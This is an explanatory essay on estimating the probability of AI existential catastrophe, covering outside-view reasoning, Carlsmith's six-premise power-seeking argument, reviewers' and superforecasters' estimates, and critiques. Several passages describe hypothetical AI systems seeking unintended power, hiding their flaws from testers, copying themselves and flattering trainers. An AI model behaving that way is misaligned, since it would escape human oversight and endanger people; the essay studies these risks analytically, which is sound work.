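# Forecasting AI existential risk: one's own model, expert opinion and how to combine them

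## What is being forecast, and what "inside view" and "outside view" mean

Forecasting AI existential risk means estimating the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and severe loss of humanity's future prospects, so it would count if people survived but AI systems permanently held power. No such catastrophe has ever happened. Researchers who have thought hard about the question, many with detailed models of how AI will develop, give probabilities from under 0.1% to over 95%.

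The highest estimate in that range is about 950 times the lowest. Part of the gap is only apparent, because people answer slightly different questions. Some estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, while others estimate the chance of any lasting loss of control, ever. Part of it arises because people know different things. But much of the gap remains among people who have read the same arguments and spent years replying to one another. If the evidence now available supports a particular figure, or a fairly narrow band, then 0.1% and 95% cannot both be close to it, and wherever the band lies, most of the people in so wide a spread are far from it. Having a careful model doesn't guarantee that a forecaster is close, since people at both ends have one.

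Surveys often include a question about global catastrophe as well, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. If AI systems permanently seized power without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet the death threshold for a global one. Two published forecasts may therefore differ only because they are about different events.

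### Probabilities, odds and scores

The probabilities here are subjective, meaning that each measures how strongly someone believes something. A person who gives an event a 20% probability is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from a jar of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Textbooks usually explain this with bets, but the jar works better here because nobody could collect their winnings after human extinction.

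A probability p can also be written as its odds, p/(1−p), or its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

Log-odds are useful because of Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves a person at 50% up to 75%, and a person at 1% up to about 2.9%. Both have added the same 1.10 to their log-odds, though the changes in percentage points are very different. On the log-odds scale, the gap between 0.1% and 1% is more than five times as wide as the gap between 50% and 60%. Someone at 0.1% would need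 evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to reach 95%, which is equivalent to doubling the odds roughly fourteen times.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of many events, about one in ten of them happens. Good calibration alone doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Suppose, for illustration, that it rains in a town on 30% of days. Ana forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Ben says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry day. He is poorly calibrated, because it rains on all of his 60% days and none of his 40% days, but his forecasts always distinguish wet days from dry ones. Statisticians call this ability discrimination.

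The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ana scores (0.3−1)² = 0.49 on wet days and 0.09 on dry ones, for an average of 0.21. Ben does better, scoring 0.16 every day. A listener who noticed his habit could do better still by reading his 60% as a certainty, but no relabelling would improve Ana's forecasts.

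The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If Ben says 60% and it rains, he scores −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Lower is again better. The Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%, where much of the dispute about AI lies. If an event occurs after one person gave it 5% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 1.00, but their log scores are 3.00 and 6.91. A forecaster who had said 0% would have an infinite log score.

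Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. With the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of q(1−p)² + (1−q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p−q), so the minimum is at p = q. It is harder to say whether anyone can test calibration on a question about extinction, since no one would be alive to record the outcome if it happened.

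### The curriculum team

The distinction between inside and outside views comes from the psychology of planning. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, and neglect past statistics.

Kahneman and Lovallo's example comes from Kahneman's own experience. In 1976 he was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a complete draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall how other teams that had started from nothing had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none among the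 rest that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Nobody disputed this, but the team dropped the subject and carried on, finishing some eight years later.

The estimate of about two years is an inside view, reasoned from the details and causes of the particular case. The figures of 40% and seven to ten years are an outside view in the original sense, a reference-class forecast, which is an estimate based on how often or how fast something happened in similar past cases. *Beware the 'inside view'* adds that the estimate on the expert's own slip of paper had agreed with everyone else's. He knew the record of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast.

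According to Kahneman, the plan misled them because the delays came from divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems, which nobody could have scheduled. Each mishap is improbable, but many are possible. For example, a project with fifty independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, fails about 40% of the time, but a planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss each one. The history of other teams already includes the effects of such mishaps, so a forecaster can account for them without identifying each one.

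Kahneman calls the close match between the forecast and the eight years a fluke. A well-chosen reference class gives only a roughly correct estimate, which can then be adjusted. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York could start with the average for women there, then raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

Better evidence comes from experiments with many subjects. In a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, cited in LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before. Like the curriculum expert, they knew how long such work had taken but did not use that knowledge in their forecasts. Planners of public works have since begun to forecast from the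 results of similar past projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed this method, called reference-class forecasting, in 2005.

### How the term spread

People later used the phrase "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists the things he had heard people who discuss AI call by that name: using reference classes, extending a trend line, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to a survey or a market, correcting for a suspected bias, starting from a low prior based on gut feeling, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" was just as mixed. It included deferring to a few trusted people, while deferring to many people was on the outside-view list. Ajeya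 Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines was on both. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* describes another meaning, in which the inside view is what someone concludes alone and the outside view also takes account of what other people have concluded.

Kokotajlo objects to the loose use of "outside view" because studies of planning gave reference classes a good reputation, and people now use the term to lend that prestige to procedures the studies never tested. One of his examples is a person who suspects that their community exaggerates AI and so lowers their own estimate "on the outside view". That person relies on intuition to decide how far to lower it, and to correct for this bias but not for others that might push the opposite way. The adjustment may be sensible, but the finding that students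 would have predicted better by recalling their last deadline is not evidence for it. Kokotajlo proposed dropping "inside view" and "outside view" and naming the procedure instead, such as a reference class, trend, analogy or deference.

Several readers of the post thought this went too far. They argued that the broad term still describes a real kind of reasoning, which uses patterns and frequencies without a causal model of the thing in question. In their view, deferring to experts fits because it assumes that experts are usually right about claims in their field, and distrusting weird claims fits because most weird claims are false. Some also said they had rarely seen the confusion, because speakers usually made clear which trend or experts they meant. They preferred to keep the term and say "an outside view".

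The reply seems right about classification, and Kokotajlo granted that there was some pattern in the lists. But two procedures that both avoid causal models can have quite different track records, so evidence for one doesn't show that the other works, and each has to be checked. For AI catastrophe, the most important confusion is between a reference-class forecast and a pooled forecast, which is one probability computed from the probabilities of several forecasters. "On the outside view it's 5%" could mean that disaster followed in 5% of comparable past cases, or that a group of experts averaged 5%. Deciding how far to trust the number requires completely different questions in the two cases.

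A related distinction is between an independent impression, which is what someone would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, and an all-things-considered estimate, which is what they believe after adjusting for what others believe. An independent impression can draw on a reference class, but not on the pooled opinion of other people.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Reference classes work best when it is obvious what belongs in them, which is not the case for AI. One natural choice is new technologies. None has wiped out humanity, so the estimate should be low, but how low depends on which technologies are counted. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as (s+1)/(n+2) after it has occurred s times in n trials. With no extinctions in 1,000 technologies, the rule gives about 0.1%. If only the 20 or so technologies that remade economies or warfare count, it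 gives about 4.5%. Both counts are illustrative, and the estimates differ by a factor of 45 solely because of which inventions are judged similar enough to include.

Another choice is past predictions of doom or deliverance. A LessWrong user called taw used it to dismiss the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, arguing that beliefs in the coming of a new world have a success rate of zero. This record is weaker evidence about extinction than it looks, because if an earlier prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it. Every living observer therefore finds a rate of zero, however dangerous the world has been. The many failed predictions do show that people come to believe in the end of the world on bad grounds. That is a good reason to examine the grounds carefully this time, but it does not give a probability.

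Another reference class is cases in which a more capable species met a less capable one. When *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, other kinds of human lived in Europe and Asia, and none of them survives. This class makes a high estimate of the risk seem reasonable. However, it contains few cases, and people tend to cite them because they ended badly. Species also evolve and compete for land and food, whereas people build AI systems and can test them before use. A person may be unsure whether to treat AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species, and that choice affects the estimate more than counting the cases in the chosen class.

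Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects self-improving machines to be a sharp break with the past, argued over this. Hanson had been recommending outside views for technology for some time. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture how an innovation will come about instead of looking up how long similar ones took. For AI, he used a reference class of four growth eras. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He projected from the jumps between eras that the next era would have a doubling time of one to two weeks. He also took the earlier transitions as evidence against a single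 AI project seizing the world, because their gains had spread fairly widely.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called this sort of dispute "reference class tennis". He could respond with his own class, which groups evolution with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that people who expect continuity will look absurdly cautious. Before the outcome is known, a person's choice of class mostly reflects what they already thought, though everyone will be able to say afterwards which past event AI resembled.

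His main objection was that people who take the outside view then refuse to consider further arguments. Suppose a student who finished the last three assignments one, one and two days early promises to finish the next one eight days early. A forecaster can reasonably predict one day and decline to hear why this time is different, because the past essays resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky compares them to balls from one barrel. Agriculture, industry and self-improving AI don't resemble each other that closely, yet people who say "outside view" about AI expect the same right to refuse further argument, and suggest that anyone who goes on arguing is showing off. Yudkowsky traced that suggestion to Hanson's remark that inside viewing lets people display inside knowledge.

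Hanson replied in the comments that he had kept engaging with the arguments for years and could hardly be accused of halting them. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. Every forecast drops some details and keeps others. Outside views keep features already well known to be useful, while inside views rely on less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference. His earlier *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) argued that a feature is "deep" or "superficial" only relative to a purpose. A hammer's weight matters for carrying it, and its colour matters for hanging it on a wall. He claimed that the study of innovation and economic growth supplies the right features for predicting machine minds, and that farming, industry and AI are alike in those features. Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of optimization, the power of a process to steer towards an outcome, and Hanson wanted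 to see that concept's track record.

The demand is a good one, because long chains of plausible steps do go wrong, often without anyone noticing, and a forecaster who can always explain why the present case is exceptional will never learn from the past. But the growth eras have no track record as a tool for forecasting AI either, and four cases are very few. Reasoning from past innovation also hasn't served Hanson especially well on timing. AI Impacts records his older view that most innovation comes in small steps and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The pace of progress since then has made that view hard to defend. The experimental support for the outside view comes from cases like homework, and Yudkowsky seems right that it stops well short of AI.

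His own alternative, set out in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), was to use causal reasoning to make a loose, qualitative prediction of a speed-up, without dates or quantities. That modesty is sensible, but someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs a probability, and "eventually some AI will improve itself very fast" does not include one. Deciding that AI no longer fits any known reference class is also an inside-view judgement, like the curriculum team's belief that their project was going well.

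The usual advice in project planning is to try several reference classes and see whether they agree. For AI existential catastrophe they don't, and no further class can settle which of them to use. This is a large part of why people turn from reference classes to pooling forecasts. Each forecaster has already made some choice among technologies, prophecies, species and mechanisms, and has turned it into a number. Combining the numbers avoids having to pick one comparison, and the errors of people who chose differently may partly cancel. It also replaces a question nobody knows how to answer, which past events AI is like, with two that researchers have at least studied on shorter-range topics: who forecasts well, and how best to combine their forecasts. However, Yudkowsky's barrel problem applies to pools too, because trusting a pool for its members' accuracy about elections and oil prices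 assumes that AI catastrophe is drawn from the same barrel as those questions.

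## Making an estimate from one detailed model and allowing for the model being wrong

A few researchers have published their own estimates step by step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control of them by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He limited the argument to systems that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

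He broke the argument into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). The other 20% is mainly for the possibility that specialised tools, which don't plan or think strategically, do most jobs just as well.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%). Carlsmith expected testing to reveal many problems, and was unsure how often an AI system would hide them successfully.
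4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%). A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a disaster of that size could still be one that people contain.
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probability that all six premises are true is the product of the six figures. The running product is 52% after the second premise, 21% after the third, 13.5% after the fourth and 5.1% after the sixth. Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one caused by a system somebody built out of curiosity. He left out catastrophes in which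 people misuse AI.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could not explain the whole change, because even if the first two premises were certain, his earlier probabilities for the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about one of the later steps or about routes outside the six premises.

### What reviewers made of the same premises

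Twelve reviewers gave their own overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. Half were at 2% or below and half at 3.5% or above. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the premises. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Carlsmith published the results from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares these results with the figures of four reviewers: the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of the phrase "outside view".

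| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 75% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 15% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
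| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 30% | 65% |

A table like this is useful mostly because it shows where people disagree. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive by 2070, but his overall estimate is tiny, mainly because of the third and fifth premises. He thought the case for power-seeking needed a stronger positive argument, and his paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five problems for the mathematical results that people cite in support of it. Garfinkel and Lifland differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise, but by a factor of about 75 overall. This shows that people can find each other's conclusions absurd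 even when they find each other's estimates for every premise fairly reasonable.

The superforecasters were closer to Carlsmith on the early steps than their 1% suggests. Their first four medians multiply to about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI, against his 13.5%. But they gave only a 5% chance that such a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and only a 40% chance that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith noted that this last question is largely ethical. Using his 95% for it would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

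Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the person in the middle on one premise may not be in the middle on the next. Other answers are harder to reconcile. The forecasters gave 80% to the first premise but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. Carlsmith pointed out that the definitions differ, but wasn't sure that they differ enough to explain the gap. The group also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The later date and the condition explain some of the difference from 1%, though treating either number as precise would be unwise.

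### How far small changes move the answer

Suppose someone thinks Carlsmith was slightly too optimistic at every step, so they add ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises and raise the last to 100%. The product is then 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50, or 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from all six of his original probabilities instead gives 1.6%. The results differ by a factor of eight, yet hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether their confidence in a claim about 2070 is 40% or 50%.

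The premises with low probabilities affect the estimate most. Raising a premise from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, whereas raising the sixth from 95% to 100% increases it by about a twentieth. Work on the third and fifth premises will therefore improve the estimate more than work on the sixth. Carlsmith ran his own version of this test and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

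### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who work together at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), see a more basic problem than imprecise inputs. Soares was the reviewer who gave the figure of over 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. One of his complaints was that Carlsmith had made the mistake Yudkowsky describes in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, which is to list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply until the outcome looks improbable.

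Yudkowsky's example is from the 2016 American election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable, but argues that Silver failed to imagine how different his view of Trump and the voters would be if Trump had already passed four stages.

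The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose that advanced AI is either easy or hard to control, with equal probability, and that catastrophe requires five safeguards to fail. If control is hard, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard considered separately therefore has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the five probabilities gives 3%. The correct answer is about 30%, because when control is hard all five safeguards fail 59% of the time. The first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, so the probabilities of each safeguard failing, given that the earlier ones failed, are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. Many people would hesitate to give probabilities as high as the last three, especially if they have read about overconfidence.

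Someone too hesitant to give any stage more than 90% will give at most 53% to an outcome with six stages and 35% to one with ten, whatever the evidence. The outcome may also happen without one of the stages. Silver's last stage was a contested convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Similarly, a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without first causing a trillion dollars of visible damage.

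Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use the method seems too strong. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, and some outcomes do require many things to happen. Carlsmith stated his probabilities conditionally and discussed these biases himself. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he said, this is only weak reassurance, because he was already used to the six-premise version. Kokotajlo's figures are more informative. His premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, so either he thought that routes to catastrophe outside the premises add a great deal of risk or he had set some of the conditional probabilities too low.

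Carlsmith's reply to the general objection was that combining the steps, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go wrong. People do neglect this. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* compares two forecasts: that Kamala Harris will be the next president, and that Joe Biden will be removed from office and Harris will become president. The second can't be more likely, since the first is true whenever the second is. It can still feel more likely because it explains how Harris would become president. A detailed story about an AI that hides its aims, copies itself to other computers and designs a virus can seem too likely for the same reason. So can a hopeful story in which an early accident frightens governments into signing a treaty.

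Experiments support this worry too. In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, Kahneman reports that people in studies of gambles overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough. So a direct guess about a long chain of events tends to be too high. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages tends to give too low an estimate if the forecaster doesn't update each one on the earlier stages having happened. Someone who gets 5% by multiplying and 20% by guessing can't assume that either number corrects the other, and needs to find the step that accounts for the difference.

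*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. Someone who thinks of ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each only a 5% chance will put the total at 40%. Soares and Lifland both objected that Carlsmith's framing treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many steps, when survival may need many steps too. Researchers might have to solve the technical problem, companies might have to use the solution, and governments might have to restrain everyone who doesn't. The objection is fair, but multiplying the probabilities of those steps invites the same mistakes and can make survival look too unlikely. It is worth calculating the chances of both catastrophe and survival, because if they don't add up to 100%, at least one is wrong.

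### A case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at nearly every mental task. Their claim is conditional on somebody building one, whereas Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070. A lasting worldwide ban would therefore lower an estimate like Carlsmith's but would not affect their claim.

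The argument starts from how developers make modern AI. They run a training process that adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the system behaves well on the training tasks. They don't write the system's goals, and nobody can read them from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals are compatible with good behaviour in training, so the system will probably end up with goals its developers didn't intend. The book's main analogy is evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who want many other things. They then argue that very few unintended goals are best served by keeping humans alive, that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity, and that its makers could not learn from a failure, since the first serious one would be fatal. The argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

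For five premises to give 95% overall, they have to average about 99% each. At 90% each, the result is 59%. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book, was much less confident about several of the premises. He allowed a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and if it doesn't, a 70% chance that better methods will. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that people notice a dangerous AI in time and shut it down, and if they don't, a 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Catastrophe requires that none of these five things happens, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He called that figure insanely high for a danger to everyone alive.

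Nearly all of the difference between his estimate and that of Yudkowsky and Soares comes from the middle three steps. If he gave safe training and better methods a 10% chance each instead of 70%, and changed nothing else, his total would be 23%. He thinks that training has made existing models friendly, and that the book relies on evolution as a metaphor without explaining why the differences between evolution and AI training don't matter. Other critics dispute the claim that developers get only one attempt. If monitoring and security improve as fast as AI does, a system that would be lethal today may no longer be lethal when it is built.

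Max Harms, another researcher at MIRI, replied to the review. He thinks that present models look friendly only because they are too weak to do serious harm, and that training on human approval teaches an AI to tell people what they want to hear. For example, an AI that slaveholders trained this way would defend slavery. He conceded that the book's main text doesn't fully examine whether the differences in the analogy matter. He also accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, mainly for omitting other routes to doom, such as misuse, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this charge and said that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier failures. He added that, unlike Trump's later primaries, the later steps towards doom still seemed uncertain to him given the earlier ones.

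Neither side can settle this from the structure of the argument, because the answer depends on how much a failure at one step should change expectations about the next. Harms also says in his reply that the book argues for a claim about the world without asking readers to give it a probability above 90%, and that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake. Their confidence rests on years of looking for solutions and not finding any. That may be good evidence for them, but a reader can't inspect it. Anyone who moves most of the way to 95% after reading the book is relying partly on Yudkowsky and Soares's judgement.

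### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should be wary of deferring too much to Yudkowsky, because his record of forecasting technology is at best mixed and he tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Around 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. A little later he thought his own small team might build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel also argued that in the 2000s Yudkowsky was far more confident of an AI catastrophe than his arguments justified, because they still had important gaps.

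Readers objected that Garfinkel had listed only failures under a title that implied a general assessment. Yudkowsky saw the importance of AI decades before most people did, and one commenter thought that both he and Hanson had done far better than most technological forecasters, though Hanson had done worse than Yudkowsky. Some also denied that Yudkowsky's belief in sudden progress belonged on a list of mistakes, since many researchers still shared it. Garfinkel defended his use of old examples by saying that it takes years to see how a forecast or an argument has held up. He also distinguished whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He later said that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

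The objection about selection is strong. A list of failures shows that someone can be badly overconfident, but not how often, and a few forecasts someone made at twenty are weak evidence about their judgment in their forties. Still, the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the present one. In both, Yudkowsky is nearly sure that a powerful technology will arrive and that extinction is the default result. This is a reason to be less swayed by his confidence, but not to think that any particular premise in the book is false. Garfinkel's own estimate of 0.4% should be discounted too, since he has no record of forecasting AI catastrophes either.

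### Allowing for an unsound argument

There is a formula for turning doubt about an argument into a change in the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, began with reports that put the chance of some disaster at, for example, one in a billion. Such a report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, and these cases don't overlap, so

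P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first product is the model's answer multiplied by the probability that the model is sound. The second is the "otherwise" figure, meaning the answer that applies if the model isn't sound, multiplied by the probability that it isn't. Suppose the argument in the one-in-a-billion report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

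An argument can be unsound in its theory, its model or its calculations. Ord and colleagues illustrate each with a case from history. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Calculation errors are the smallest concern for an estimate like Carlsmith's, which involves five multiplications. It is much easier to go wrong in the theory, which includes the claim that capable planners tend to seek power, or in the model, which includes the choice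 of six premises.

Allowing for the model being wrong moves both very high and very low estimates toward what the forecaster would say without the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster's model gives a 95% chance of existential catastrophe, and that the forecaster is 60% confident the model is sound and would otherwise say 10%. The estimate is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 61%. A second forecaster has a model that gives 0.1%, is 90% confident in it, and would also otherwise say 10%. That estimate is 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10, or about 1.1%. The first forecaster has moved 34 percentage points and the second only one, but in log-odds they have moved almost equally far, by 2.5 and 2.4, even though the second had only a quarter as much doubt about the model.

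Extreme estimates require extreme confidence in the model. If someone would put the risk at 10% should their model be wrong, they need to be at least 99% sure that the model is sound to give an overall estimate below 0.1%, even if the model implies that catastrophe is impossible. To give an estimate above 95%, they need to be at least 94% sure, even if the model implies that catastrophe is inevitable. Thorstad's 0.00002% is even harder to defend as an overall estimate. Even with a risk of only 1% if his argument is mistaken, the chance of a mistake could be at most one in 50,000. Perhaps he meant the figure only as the result of taking Carlsmith's premises one by one, which would be reasonable.

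Published error rates show how hard it is to justify such confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists ran a particle collider at Brookhaven for five years on the basis of a flawed safety argument. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, which is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, for the same reason as the record of failed doomsday predictions. The corrected argument still showed a very low risk. These errors occurred in established sciences, and an argument about machines that didn't exist when it was written is surely more likely to be unsound, though nobody has measured how much more.

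A forecaster can test a model as well as guess P(A), the probability that its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues recommend asking other people to reproduce the result independently, appointing a team to look for flaws in it, and checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. The last test suits Carlsmith's model fairly well, because the reasoning that predicts a permanent loss of control also implies that lesser episodes of unwanted power-seeking should come first. It would count against the model if these didn't occur as AI systems became more capable. Seeing them would support its earlier premises, but would be weaker evidence on whether people could contain a much larger episode.

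### Choosing the "otherwise" figure

P(X | not A) is the harder input to estimate. It is the probability a person would give to X after learning that their argument was unsound, but not what was wrong with it. Few people would give an unfamiliar catastrophe a 50% chance merely because they had no argument about it, so feeling that one would then know nothing is a poor reason to choose 50%. Zero is also wrong, because if Carlsmith's argument fails, people could still misuse AI, and AI systems could still take power by a route he didn't consider.

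How much the choice matters depends on the model. The table shows the two forecasters above and a third, who is 80% confident in a model that gives 5%. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Otherwise figure | Model 95%, 60% confident | Model 5%, 80% confident | Model 0.1%, 90% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 57% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 61% | 6% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 69% | 10% | 3.1% |

The forecaster with the pessimistic model can be vague about the risk if the model is wrong and still say "somewhat more likely than not". For the forecaster with the optimistic model, that risk determines almost the whole estimate. If it is 10%, the case in which the model is wrong contributes more than nine-tenths of the final 1.1%. That forecaster should spend less time refining the model and more time working out what would follow if it failed.

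One way to get the figure is to build a second model that doesn't rely on the doubtful parts of the first. For example, someone who doubts that AI systems will seek power can estimate the chance that people will gradually give these systems so much control over the economy and government that they can't take it back. The second model needs different assumptions to be of much help. If both models assume that governments will respond badly, both may be wrong for the same reason. Other ways are to recall what one believed before building the model, or to use a reference class, though it's hard to choose one.

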